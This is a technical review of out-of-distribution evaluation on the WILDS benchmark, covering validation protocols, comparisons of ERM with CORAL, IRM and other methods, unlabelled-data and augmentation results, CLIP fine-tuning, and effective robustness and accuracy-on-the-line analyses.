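A model that identifies species by their backgrounds will still do well on validation photos from familiar cameras, but photos from new cameras are more likely to expose its reliance on backgrounds. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that models with high accuracy in training-domain validation often do badly on the test domain, and attributes this to misleading correlations of this kind in the validation set.

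DomainBed, by contrast, had found that training-domain validation, which corresponds to ID validation in WILDS, did better than validating on left-out domains. For ERM the difference was 3.2 points on average, but most of it came from Colored MNIST, where accuracy was 52.0% with training-domain validation and 34.2% with left-out domains. In that dataset the link between a digit's colour and its label changes from domain to domain, so the settings that work best on a left-out domain can be the wrong ones for the test domain. Over the other six datasets, the difference averaged 0.8 points.

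Koh and colleagues suggest that the number of domains explains part of the disagreement. TerraIncognita, a DomainBed dataset, also consists of camera-trap photos, but from only four locations. Holding out one for testing and another for validation leaves two for training. In iWildCam, 243 cameras remain for training after 32 are set aside for validation. ERM scores 46.2% on TerraIncognita with leave-one-domain-out validation and 47.2% with training-domain validation, so training-domain validation does better there, the reverse of the result on iWildCam.

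DomainBed's domains can be very unlike each other. Choosing settings by holding out training domains works best when the training and test domains resemble random draws from one large collection, as in iWildCam. In PACS, which is part of DomainBed, settings that help a model trained on photos and paintings to recognise cartoons may help little with sketches.

WILDS tests the model that did best on the OOD validation set. DomainBed instead retrains with the chosen settings on all the training domains, so the model it tests has not been validated on a new domain.

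The two findings are therefore compatible. Holding out domains for validation makes sense when there are many similar ones, but much less sense when there are only three or four. Camelyon17 is an awkward case because its single validation hospital is a poor guide to the test hospital. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* uses training-domain validation to keep test data out of model selection, but doubts that this is the best rule and leaves the question open.

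Newer work has not settled whether to choose models by training-domain or out-of-distribution (OOD) validation. Nguyen and colleagues follow the convention of each benchmark, using training-domain validation on the DomainBed datasets and OOD validation on iWildCam.

### The leaderboard's rules

WILDS has two leaderboards. The main one is for training methods. Its entries use the official data and the default network for each dataset, with no external data beyond what that network was pretrained on. The other leaderboard accepts new network designs and extra pretraining data.

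Koh and colleagues ask developers to try a method on every dataset it can handle, to use the test sets only for the final evaluation, and to report both ID and OOD scores. They would still consider a method that worked well on only one type of shift a substantial advance. The documentation also warns against developing a method on Camelyon17 alone, despite its short training time, because the results vary so much between seeds.

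An official script calculates the scores from files of predictions and combines the replicates, but it cannot check how someone chose the model. The software package supplies the test labels along with the test images, so a developer could tune on them without anyone noticing, and the benchmark relies on developers to follow the rule against doing so.

### Papers that depart from the protocol

Many papers use WILDS data with a different network, image size or training set. Their scores are not directly comparable with the official ones, but they can still show that one method beats another if both methods had the same network, pretraining, augmentation and amount of tuning.

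Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples*, tested a method called DCCL on two WILDS datasets. It trains a network to give similar features to images of the same class from different domains, and to keep those features close to the ones it had after pretraining. All the models in their comparison start from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet:

| Method | Camelyon17, average accuracy | iWildCam, macro F1 |
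|---|---|---|
| ERM, official baseline | 70.3 | 31.0 |
| ERM, Wei and colleagues | 88.7 | 31.3 |
| DCCL | 96.7 | 32.7 |

On Camelyon17, DCCL scores 26.4 points higher than the official ERM baseline, but the other version of ERM already scores 18.4 points higher than that baseline. The official version trains a DenseNet-121 from random weights, while the other starts from a pretrained ResNet-50, so pretraining probably explains much of the difference. On iWildCam, where both versions use a pretrained ResNet-50, their scores are almost the same.

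The fair estimate of DCCL's gain on Camelyon17 is therefore at most 8.0 points, and some of that may come from augmentation. DCCL uses stronger random colour changes than usual, while in the paper's main comparison on Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects, ERM had only the standard ones. Giving ERM the stronger changes lowered its accuracy there from 67.6% to 66.8%. But hospitals stain their tissue differently, so colour changes could matter much more on Camelyon17. If ERM had only the standard changes there too, the comparison mixes the effects of the method and the augmentation.

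Wei and colleagues give no error bars for these results. With three runs per method and the official standard deviation of 1.3 points, DCCL's lead of 1.4 points on iWildCam would be only 1.3 times its standard error. Its lead of 8.0 points on Camelyon17 would be inconclusive if pretrained networks varied as much between runs as the official baseline. But ERM in *HypCBC* varied by only 0.2 points between runs, and with that little variation the lead would be far larger than chance could explain.

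Nguyen and colleagues are more explicit about their departure. They shrink the iWildCam photos to 224 by 224 pixels, a quarter of the area the official baseline uses, and state that their experiment is meant as a controlled comparison of related methods rather than to match the leaderboard. Their method, MESSI, combines several small networks called experts and aligns the features of different cameras only where the same expert handles them. It reaches a macro F1 of 33.2 at new cameras, against 28.0 for OMoE and 26.7 for GMoE, two earlier methods that also combine experts.

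All three methods use the same main network, number of experts, learning rate and 150,000 training steps. Nguyen and colleagues chose this long schedule because MESSI learns slowly at first, so the shared settings favour the new method instead of the baseline. The bias is probably small, because they select each model on the OOD validation set and can use an earlier checkpoint for the other two methods if longer training makes them worse.

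The results of this experiment also lack error bars, but MESSI's lead of 5.2 points over OMoE is four times the official baseline's standard deviation, so it is unlikely to be chance. The experiment gives good evidence that MESSI beats two similar methods on small photos, but it doesn't test whether MESSI beats ordinary training, because it doesn't include ERM.

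## What comparisons of methods on WILDS have found

In 2021, Koh and colleagues compared ERM with CORAL, IRM and Group DRO, and ERM usually performed best. The table gives the mean official score on each test set, with standard deviations across replicates in brackets.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | CORAL | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam2020 | 31.0 (1.3) | 23.9 (2.1) | 32.8 (0.1) | 15.1 (4.9) |
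| Camelyon17 | 70.3 (6.4) | 68.4 (7.3) | 59.5 (7.7) | 64.2 (8.1) |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 (0.4) | 23.0 (0.3) | 28.4 (0.3) | 8.2 (1.1) |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.2 (0.3) | 22.4 (0.6) | 17.9 (0.5) | 15.6 (0.3) |
| GlobalWheat | 51.2 (1.8) | 47.9 (2.0) | – | – |
| CivilComments | 56.0 (3.6) | 70.0 (2.0) | 65.6 (1.3) | 66.3 (2.1) |
| FMoW | 32.3 (1.3) | 30.8 (0.8) | 31.7 (1.2) | 30.0 (1.4) |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 (0.06) | 0.39 (0.06) | 0.44 (0.06) | 0.43 (0.07) |
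| Amazon | 53.8 (0.8) | 53.3 (0.0) | 52.9 (0.8) | 52.4 (0.8) |
| Py150 | 67.9 (0.1) | 65.9 (0.1) | 65.9 (0.1) | 64.3 (0.2) |

ERM has the higher score in 24 of the 28 comparisons. Some of its leads are far too large to be due to chance, such as 21.7 points over IRM on RxRx1. Others are too small to mean much, such as 0.6 points over CORAL on FMoW, where the standard error of the difference is about 1.0. In the other four comparisons, CORAL has a small lead over ERM on iWildCam, and all three methods beat ERM on CivilComments by 9.6 to 14.0 points.

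Koh and colleagues point out that CORAL was designed for domain adaptation and Group DRO for subpopulation shift, so neither was designed for most of the WILDS tasks. IRM was designed for most of them, but it scored lowest on six of the nine datasets on which they tested it.

### Why the baselines failed

On several datasets, CORAL and IRM already do badly on the data they train on. The molecules are the clearest case:

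| Method | Average precision, training molecules | Average precision, test molecules | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 36.1 | 27.2 | 8.9 |
| CORAL | 20.0 | 17.9 | 2.1 |
| IRM | 15.9 | 15.6 | 0.3 |

IRM does almost as well on new scaffolds as on its training molecules, but only because it has learned so little about either. For this check, Koh and colleagues even turned off dropout, which makes the training data harder to fit by randomly disabling parts of a network during training. ERM reached 36.1 with dropout disabling half of the units. Smaller penalties gave better results, and the best weights, 0.1 for CORAL and 1 for IRM, were the smallest tried.

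RxRx1 shows a similar pattern. On held-out images from the training batches, ERM identifies 35.9% of the treatments, CORAL 34.0%, Group DRO 28.1% and IRM 9.9%. Each batch contains a single cell type, so a penalty on differences between batches also penalises differences between liver cells and bone cells, which the network may need. Batch effects can also resemble the effects of the treatments. For example, a richer growth medium and a treatment that activates growth genes both make cells multiply, so a network that ignores the effect of the medium may miss the effect of the treatment.

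Koh and colleagues suspect that a bias in the penalty affected IRM's result on iWildCam. The penalty for a domain is the square of a gradient, which is zero when the shared classifier is already the best one for that domain. Squaring a noisy gradient would overestimate the penalty, so the usual estimator splits a domain's examples into two halves and multiplies their gradients. This works if the halves are independent, but in a tiny domain they are not. If a camera trap has only two photos, with gradients of +1 and −1, the mean gradient is 0, so the penalty should be 0, but the product is −1. Training can then lower the total loss by pushing the two gradients further apart, which serves no purpose.

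The bias is probably only part of the explanation. It shrinks as a domain grows, and for the median trap, which has 194 photos, it is about 1/193 of the variance of the gradients. The smallest traps do have a large influence, because the WILDS code samples all traps equally often. But IRM fails just as badly on RxRx1, where a training domain has about 1,230 images and the bias should be negligible.

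On CivilComments, the gains came from resampling. Ordinary training with the same sampling as CORAL and IRM but without their penalties scored 66.2% in the worst group, compared with 65.6% for CORAL and 66.3% for IRM. Group DRO beat plain reweighting of toxic and non-toxic comments by 0.8 points, which is less than the standard error of about 1.0. Group DRO with finer groups (512 domains, one for every combination of label and identities) did about as well as the other versions.

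Nguyen and colleagues offer a more general explanation for the failure of methods like CORAL and IRM. Let $Z$ be the features, $Y$ the label and $D$ the domain, and let $I$ stand for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. They consider a method that looks for the features with the highest value of

$$I(Z;Y) - \lambda \sum_{i<j} I(Z;D \mid Y, D \in \{i,j\})$$

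The first term rewards features that reveal the label. The sum penalises features that reveal which of two domains an example comes from, once the label is known. Each new domain adds non-negative terms to the sum, so the highest value of the objective cannot rise. Three hospitals form 3 pairs, but 243 camera traps form 29,403. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the best features must be fully invariant across all pairs, adding domains cannot increase the information they carry about the label.

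More domains don't necessarily make a model worse at a new camera, because the lost information may be about backgrounds that are misleading there anyway. In experiments on DomainBed, accuracy on new domains first rose and then fell as the researchers added training domains. They kept the training budget fixed, so less training per domain may have contributed to the fall. The 2021 baselines fit the theory only loosely. CORAL does badly with 44,930 scaffolds, as the theory would suggest, but it beats ERM with 243 cameras and trails it by 10.8 points with three hospitals. Underfitting can't explain the hospital result, because CORAL is more accurate than ERM at the hospitals used for training. Features that agree across only three hospitals may not carry over to another.

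### Unlabelled data

*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* tests whether methods do better with more inputs, even without labels. Its researchers added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the datasets and left the labelled data and metrics unchanged. They compared three kinds of method with ERM:

- CORAL and DANN try to give labelled and unlabelled examples similar features. DANN trains a second classifier to tell the two sets apart, and penalises features that make this easy.
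- Pseudo-Label, FixMatch and Noisy Student label the extra examples with the model's own predictions and then train on them. FixMatch predicts a label from a lightly altered image and trains on a heavily altered copy. Noisy Student finishes training one model, uses it to label the data for the next, and repeats this.
- SwAV and masked language modelling pretrain a network on the unlabelled data before ordinary training. SwAV learns to put altered copies of an image in the same cluster, while masked language modelling fills in hidden words.

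These are the scores on the official test sets. The last column is for SwAV on images and masked language modelling on text.

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | DANN | Pseudo-Label | FixMatch | Noisy Student | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam2020 | 32.2 (1.2) | 27.9 (0.4) | 31.9 (1.4) | 30.3 (0.4) | 31.0 (1.3) | 32.1 (0.7) | 29.0 (2.0) |
| Camelyon17 | 82.0 (7.4) | 77.9 (6.6) | 68.4 (9.2) | 67.7 (8.2) | 71.0 (4.9) | 86.7 (1.7) | 91.4 (2.0) |
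| FMoW | 34.8 (1.5) | 34.1 (0.6) | 34.6 (1.7) | 33.7 (0.2) | 32.1 (2.0) | 37.8 (0.6) | 36.3 (1.0) |
| PovertyMap | 0.49 (0.06) | 0.36 (0.08) | 0.33 (0.10) | – | 0.30 (0.11) | 0.42 (0.11) | 0.45 (0.05) |
| GlobalWheat | 50.5 (1.7) | – | – | 42.7 (4.8) | – | 49.3 (3.7) | – |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 28.3 (0.1) | 26.6 (0.2) | 20.4 (0.8) | 19.7 (0.1) | – | 27.5 (0.1) | – |
| CivilComments | 66.6 (1.6) | – | – | 66.9 (2.6) | – | – | 65.7 (2.3) |
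| Amazon | 54.2 (0.8) | 53.3 (0.0) | 53.3 (0.0) | 52.3 (1.1) | – | – | 53.9 (0.7) |

ERM is ahead in 30 of the 35 comparisons, although it uses none of the extra data. (On CivilComments, it samples toxic and non-toxic comments equally often, which is why its result is 66.6% rather than 56.0%.) The clearest leads over ERM are SwAV's on Camelyon17, at 3.9 times its standard error, and Noisy Student's on FMoW, at 3.2 times. Noisy Student's lead on Camelyon17 is 2.0 times its standard error, and SwAV's on FMoW is only 1.4 times.

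Poor tuning or faulty code is an unlikely explanation. The researchers tuned every method separately on each dataset, in more than 600 experiments. They also tested their code on a standard task, training on photos and testing on sketches, where every method except CORAL beat ERM.

"Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation" gives several reasons for the limited success. The methods that worked rely heavily on data augmentation, and there are few good ways to alter a molecule or a review without changing its label. FixMatch trains on its own predictions from the start, when many of them are wrong, whereas Noisy Student waits until its first model has finished training. On PovertyMap, the model predicts a number instead of a class, which most of these methods were not designed to do. The text model had already trained on text much like online comments and reviews, so more of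 it added little.

The unlabelled photos for iWildCam come from 3,215 other cameras, none of them test cameras. These photos still contain useful information, since training with their true labels raises ERM's macro F1 from 32.2 to 44.0, but no method got any of this gain without the labels. On CivilComments, even the true labels raise worst-group accuracy only from 66.6% to 69.4%, so there was little to gain from the unlabelled comments.

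In six of the eight datasets, including Camelyon17 and FMoW, the unlabelled data come from the test domains, so SwAV's 91.4% is a domain adaptation result. It applies to a hospital that can supply thousands of its own unlabelled images before training.

### Data augmentation

The ERM runs in the last table already include augmentation on the photos and satellite images. The researchers randomly changed colours, contrast and geometry with a method called RandAugment, and blanked out part of each image. They also ran ERM without these changes:

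| Dataset | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 70.8 (7.2) | 82.0 (7.4) |
| iWildCam2020 | 30.6 (1.1) | 32.2 (1.2) |
| FMoW | 33.7 (1.5) | 34.8 (1.5) |
| PovertyMap | 0.50 (0.07) | 0.49 (0.06) |

Only the gain on Camelyon17 is clearly larger than chance would produce. Random colour changes imitate the differences in staining between hospitals, so the network can't rely on one hospital's stain colour. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which augmentation designed for stains closed the gap between hospitals on a variant of these data. Differences between camera traps' backgrounds are harder to imitate, because changing a photo's colours leaves the same trees in the same places.

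Data augmentation improves ERM by 11.2 points on Camelyon17 without using domain labels or unlabelled images. This gain accounts for more than half of SwAV's 20.6-point lead over ERM without augmentation.

### Fine-tuning CLIP

Most WILDS baselines for images start from a network pretrained on ImageNet. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, instead learned from pairs of images and captions from the internet. It has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. For a batch of $B$ pairs, training minimises

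$$-\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log \frac{\exp(f(I_i) \cdot g(T_i))}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} \exp(f(I_i) \cdot g(T_j))}$$

plus the same expression with images and captions exchanged. Here $f(I_i)$ and $g(T_i)$ are the outputs for the $i$-th image and its caption, scaled to the same length. The loss is low when each image is more similar to its own caption than to the others in the batch. CLIP can then classify photos without further training, by choosing the most similar of a list of captions such as "a photo of an ocelot". This is called zero-shot classification.

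Further training on labelled data, or fine-tuning, usually makes CLIP better at a particular task but can make it less robust to shifts. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) proposes a simple remedy called WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the network before and after fine-tuning:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{zero-shot}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

The paper reports better results on both FMoW and iWildCam. But it includes results for the best value of $\alpha$, which can't be worse than the results without averaging, because $\alpha = 1$ is the fine-tuned model. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.5, *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) found that models did better on iWildCam without averaging. Zero-shot CLIP is poor at recognising these animals, so moving halfway back to it loses more than it preserves. The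 same averaging improved every model on photos and sketches of everyday objects, where zero-shot CLIP is strong.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, average several fine-tuned models instead. Researchers normally fine-tune many versions of a network and discard all but one. To make a greedy soup, they start with the version that has the best validation accuracy, try adding the others in descending order, and keep each one only if validation accuracy does not fall. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run. With 72 versions of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, the soup beat the best single version by 81.0% to 80.4% on ImageNet and by 50.8% to 47.8% on five shifted test sets. They also used soups on WILDS, and one made from a large CLIP model led the iWildCam leaderboard until late 2022.

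In *Finetune like you pretrain*, Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) then beat that soup by 2.3 points of macro F1 at familiar cameras and 2.7 at new ones. Their method, FLYP, turns each label into a caption and continues with CLIP's original loss, whereas ordinary fine-tuning switches to a standard classification loss. For each image, the original loss treats the captions of all other images in the batch as wrong answers, even when they have the same label. This happens often in iWildCam, where about a third of the photos are empty, so a batch of 256 has roughly 85 images with that label. Even so, correcting for these overlaps made the results worse. Training the text network as well, but with the ordinary loss, also did worse than FLYP. Goyal and colleagues do not know why the original loss works so well.

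The 2.7-point lead is about twice the standard deviation of the official ERM baseline. Goyal and colleagues chose their settings on data from cameras seen in training, rather than on the OOD validation set that WILDS allows.

Augmentation still helps when a model is trained with FLYP. *SAFLEX* (2024) presents a method that learns how much weight to give each altered image and which label to attach to it. On iWildCam, FLYP did better with RandAugment than alone, and better still with SAFLEX.

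FLYP and the soup both start from a large CLIP model, so FLYP's lead comes mainly from fine-tuning. A cleaner comparison uses the same smaller CLIP model for every method. In that comparison, FLYP beats ordinary fine-tuning by an average of 4.2 points over seven shifted test sets. Only two of these, iWildCam and FMoW, come from WILDS, and the average mixes macro F1 with two kinds of accuracy.

Ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP is also ERM, but it starts from a different pretrained network. When a paper compares a CLIP model with the official ERM baseline on iWildCam, the network, the pretraining data and often the image size all differ, so the gap between their scores is not evidence for a new training method. Measuring a method's own contribution requires comparing it with ERM on the same pretrained network, while ERM has to be run on both networks to measure the contribution of pretraining.

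### Whether the test domains are still new

A test camera is new to a model only if the pretraining data contain no photos from it. The iWildCam photos come from a public online collection, and CLIP learned from images and text on the internet, so its pretraining data may include some of them. FMoW's test images date from 2016 and after, so they are new to a network pretrained on ImageNet's older photos but not necessarily to CLIP. For Py150, the WILDS team moved every repository that the pretraining data contained into the training set. Nobody can do this for CLIP without access to its training data, which OpenAI has not released.

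CLIP's weak zero-shot results on iWildCam suggest that it did not memorise the species in these photos. But a model can benefit from seeing test-domain images without their labels. On Camelyon17, SwAV pretraining on unlabelled patches from the test hospital raised accuracy from 82.0% to 91.4%. On FMoW, however, SwAV gained only 1.5 points from unlabelled test-period images.

The problem is worse for large multimodal models, which take images and text as input and answer in words. The WILDS test images and their labels have been public since 2020, so a recent model may have trained on both. CLIP is the only model in the comparisons above that combines images and text, and it can only match one to the other. A convincing test of a newer model would need photos from cameras set up after its training data ended.

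### Recent methods against ERM

Jiang and colleagues compare their method LADDER and five others with ERM on FMoW. All start from the same pretrained ResNet-50, with five runs each:

| Method | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, worst region |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46.7 (1.0) | 30.7 (1.9) |
| IRM | 46.7 (0.5) | 29.1 (1.8) |
| EQRM | 46.9 (0.6) | 28.9 (1.6) |
| DSNR | 45.5 (0.9) | 27.0 (1.9) |
| RDM | 47.2 (1.2) | 29.6 (1.7) |
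| ARM-CML | 47.9 (0.4) | 29.5 (1.5) |
| LADDER | 50.2 (0.3) | 31.5 (0.7) |

On the official metric, worst-region accuracy, all five earlier methods, including DSNR from 2026, score below ERM, and LADDER's small lead could easily be due to chance. LADDER's lead in accuracy across all images is nearly eight times the standard error. However, a version that weights the classifiers equally achieves most of that lead, so little of it comes from the paper's main idea of favouring classifiers from similar domains.

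ERM also scores lower here than in the official baseline, which used a different network and reached 53.0% over all images and 32.3% in the worst region. LADDER scores below both figures. It improves on this version of ERM but might not improve on a stronger one.

In the same paper's iWildCam results, IRM, EQRM and RDM, which classify each photo separately, have macro F1 scores of 6.2, 10.5 and 9.0, all below ERM's 11.2. DSNR, ARM-CML and LADDER, which first use a set of unlabelled test photos, all score above ERM, but only ARM-CML's lead is clearly larger than chance. An ecologist with a batch of photos from a new camera could legitimately use those photos in this way, but the standard WILDS setting does not allow it, and ERM does not have this extra information.

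A method that does best on one dataset may also do poorly on another. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* compares eight specialised methods under the same conditions, though not on WILDS data. One of them, MBCD, has the highest average accuracy at recognising kitchen activities from video and sound, with 64.9% against ERM's 59.8%. At diagnosing motor faults it comes last, with 69.1% against ERM's 69.9%.

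The next table compares some of the higher WILDS scores with the official baselines and lists the conditions for each. DCCL is Wei and colleagues' method, and MESSI is Nguyen and colleagues'.

| Dataset and metric | Method | Starting network | Extra data | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, average accuracy | ERM, official | DenseNet-121, random weights | None | 70.3 |
| | ERM with augmentation | DenseNet-121, random weights | None | 82.0 |
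| | ERM of Wei and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | None | 88.7 |
| | SwAV | DenseNet-121, random weights | Unlabelled patches from the test hospital | 91.4 |
| | DCCL | ResNet-50, ImageNet | None | 96.7 |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | ERM, official | ResNet-50, ImageNet | None | 31.0 |
| | DCCL | ResNet-50, ImageNet | None | 32.7 |
| | MESSI, smaller photos | Mixture of experts | None | 33.2 |
| | ERM with augmentation | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Labelled photos from 3,215 more cameras | 44.0 |
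| FMoW, worst-region accuracy | ERM, official | Default network | None | 32.3 |
| | Noisy Student | Default network | Unlabelled images from the test period | 37.8 |
| | ERM with augmentation | Default network | Labelled images from the test period | 58.7 |

On Camelyon17, augmentation and pretraining raise ERM's score by 12 to 18 points without any domain generalisation method. On iWildCam, the two specialised methods from 2025 and 2026 score within about two points of the official 2021 baseline. FLYP scores higher than both with a large CLIP model, since it beat the previous record by 2.7 points and that record was at least 32.8, CORAL's score. On FMoW, labelled images from the test period improve results far more than any method in the table, but someone who needs predictions for next year's images won't have those labels.

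## Whether out-of-distribution gains are more than in-distribution gains

Koh and colleagues ask developers to report ID and OOD scores together. A model can get a higher OOD score because it loses less performance under the shift or because it is better overall, and readers can't tell which from the OOD score alone. For example, a larger network may recognise animals better at every camera, including new ones, while relying on backgrounds as much as the smaller network did. That improvement is still useful to an ecologist with a new camera. But if a paper presents its method as a remedy for distribution shift, readers need to know whether a larger network or longer training would have produced the same gain.

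### Effective robustness

Effective robustness is the difference between a model's OOD score and the OOD score one would expect from its ID score. Miller and colleagues credit the idea to Taori and colleagues, who had studied ImageNet models. To measure it, one trains many ordinary models of varying quality, plots their OOD accuracy against their ID accuracy and fits a curve $\beta$ through the points. The effective robustness of a new model $f$ is its height above the curve:

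$$\text{effective robustness}(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)), \qquad \beta(x) = \Phi(a\,\Phi^{-1}(x) + b)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of the area under a standard bell curve to the left of $z$. Its inverse, the probit, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. The step from 50% to 60% is as long on the probit scale as the step from 90% to 93.8%. When both axes use the probit scale, $\beta$ is a straight line with slope $a$ and offset $b$.

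In the following example all the numbers are invented, with $a = 1$ and $b = -0.588$:

| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | OOD accuracy expected from the curve | Effective robustness | ID-OOD gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 |
| Method X | 83.5 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 0.0 | 18.5 |
| Method Y | 80.0 | 63.0 | 60.0 | 3.0 | 17.0 |
| ERM with half its answers spoiled | 40.0 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

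Method X improves OOD accuracy by five points over ERM, but any ordinary model with an ID accuracy of 83.5% would match it. Method Y improves OOD accuracy by only three points, but it does better than any ordinary model with the same ID accuracy. X is still the better choice for use in the new domain. Y is more interesting to a researcher because its gain might add to the gain from using a better network.

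X's gap is also 1.5 points smaller than ERM's, so the gap can narrow even when a model stays exactly on the curve.

The last row shows how a worse model can score higher on effective robustness. If a program replaces a random half of ERM's answers with wrong ones, both in-distribution and OOD accuracy halve, but the result lies ten points above the curve. Miller and colleagues describe a similar trick with random guesses. Effective robustness is therefore useful only in a model whose OOD score is also good.

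### Accuracy on the line

The method needs a curve that ordinary models actually follow. Miller and colleagues looked for one in more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, on ten or so kinds of shift. Three of their datasets come from WILDS. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in OOD scores that the fitted line accounts for, after the probit scaling:

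| Dataset | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |
| Camelyon17 | Various networks and seeds | No precise trend |

On FMoW, pretraining a network on ImageNet or changing its settings, training time or amount of training data only moved it along the line. On iWildCam, pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch, and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also affected the relationship. Miller and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps with new camera angles because ImageNet's photos show objects from many viewpoints, whereas satellite images are always taken from above. They also found a less regular trend on iWildCam with a different ID split, so the choice of ID setting matters here too.

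$R^2$ rises with the range of models in the plot, so a few very poor models can make it high even when others lie far from the line. Many differences between methods on WILDS are only one or two points, so a paper would need to show how far ordinary models with similar scores scatter around the line. For this reason, Miller and colleagues recommend plotting a new method among the relevant existing models.

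They also offer a simple model of why a line should appear at all. Suppose that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points in $d$ dimensions, with centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. A linear classifier decides by the sign of $\theta \cdot x$, where $\theta$ has length 1, so its accuracy is $\Phi(\theta \cdot \mu / \sigma)$. The shift changes $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu + \beta_0\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and $\sigma$ to $\gamma\sigma$. Then

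$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\beta_0}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta \cdot \Delta$$

Without the last term, this is a straight line. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any fixed one, so $\theta \cdot \Delta$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.01 for 10,000 dimensions.

The linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy doesn't hold if the shift is not random with respect to what the models have learned. With a new hospital's stain, for example, $\theta \cdot \Delta$ is large for a model that relies on colour and small for one that relies on cell nuclei. Two models with the same ID accuracy can then have very different OOD accuracies, as they do on Camelyon17.

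### The 2021 baselines against their ID scores

WILDS has too few baselines to fit a curve relating in-distribution (ID) scores to out-of-distribution (OOD) scores, but differences in ID scores explain much of the difference in OOD scores. The table compares ID scores, measured on held-out data from batches and cameras seen in training, with the official OOD scores.

| Method | RxRx1: ID | RxRx1: OOD | OOD as share of ID | iWildCam: ID | iWildCam: OOD | OOD as share of ID |
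|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 35.9 | 29.9 | 83% | 47.0 | 31.0 | 66% |
| CORAL | 34.0 | 28.4 | 84% | 43.5 | 32.8 | 75% |
| Group DRO | 28.1 | 23.0 | 82% | 37.5 | 23.9 | 64% |
| IRM | 9.9 | 8.2 | 83% | 22.4 | 15.1 | 67% |
| ERM, reweighted classes | – | – | – | 42.2 | 26.2 | 62% |

On RxRx1, every method keeps between 82% and 84% of its in-distribution accuracy when tested on new batches, so none loses a noticeably smaller share than ERM does.

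On iWildCam, CORAL's OOD score is higher than its ID score would suggest. Its ID score is 43.5, which would correspond to an OOD score between 27.0 and 29.3 at the other four methods' ratios of OOD to ID score. CORAL's OOD score is 32.8, which is 3.5 to 5.8 points higher than this estimate but only 1.8 points higher than ERM's. The larger gap is suggestive at best, with three runs per method and so few models to compare, but it would not be visible from OOD scores alone.

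The later record-setting result from FLYP, the method for fine-tuning CLIP, looks more like Method X's. FLYP's lead over the previous best model was almost as large at cameras seen in training as at new ones, so better recognition in general may explain nearly all of the lead.

### When better ID scores go with worse OOD scores

*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) plotted ID against OOD accuracy for 172 pairs of datasets and found that the straight line is only one of several patterns. Some plots showed a clear rising relationship. In others the points formed a vertical line (similar ID accuracy, very different OOD accuracy), a horizontal line (no model does well under the shift) or a shapeless cloud. No plot showed OOD accuracy falling as ID accuracy rose.

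*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* argues that earlier studies missed cases where out-of-distribution performance falls as in-distribution performance rises because of the models they chose. Its main experiment uses ten networks that the WILDS group had trained on Camelyon17 with different seeds. The researchers kept each network's features fixed and retrained only its last layer, with ten seeds and for one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 ERM models. They then trained another 24,000 with a method that fits 24 classifiers at once and penalises them for relying on the same features.

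Within most of the ten networks, longer training raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy. This pattern was obvious in the 24,000 more varied models. They also showed a rising trend, which suggests that OOD accuracy peaks and then declines as the classifier adapts further to the training hospitals. When the researchers plotted only the ERM models trained for ten epochs, with all ten networks in one chart, the points formed a vertical line instead of falling lines.

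This is good evidence that a trade-off exists on Camelyon17, but weaker evidence that it matters much in ordinary training. The ERM models differed little in ID accuracy, and some of the falling trends were visible only in enlarged plots. The clearest trends appeared only with a method designed to produce unusual classifiers. However, the same paper found inverse correlations on four of five other datasets using standard training methods. On Waterbirds, the epoch with the best ID accuracy was often a poor choice for OOD accuracy.

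### The misspecification argument

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, treat a strong positive trend as a bad sign for a benchmark, even though it means that improving a model in the ordinary way also improves it under the shift. Their concern is spurious correlations, which are shortcuts that work in the training data and fail elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model for detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the patients in its training images already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to detect the tube.

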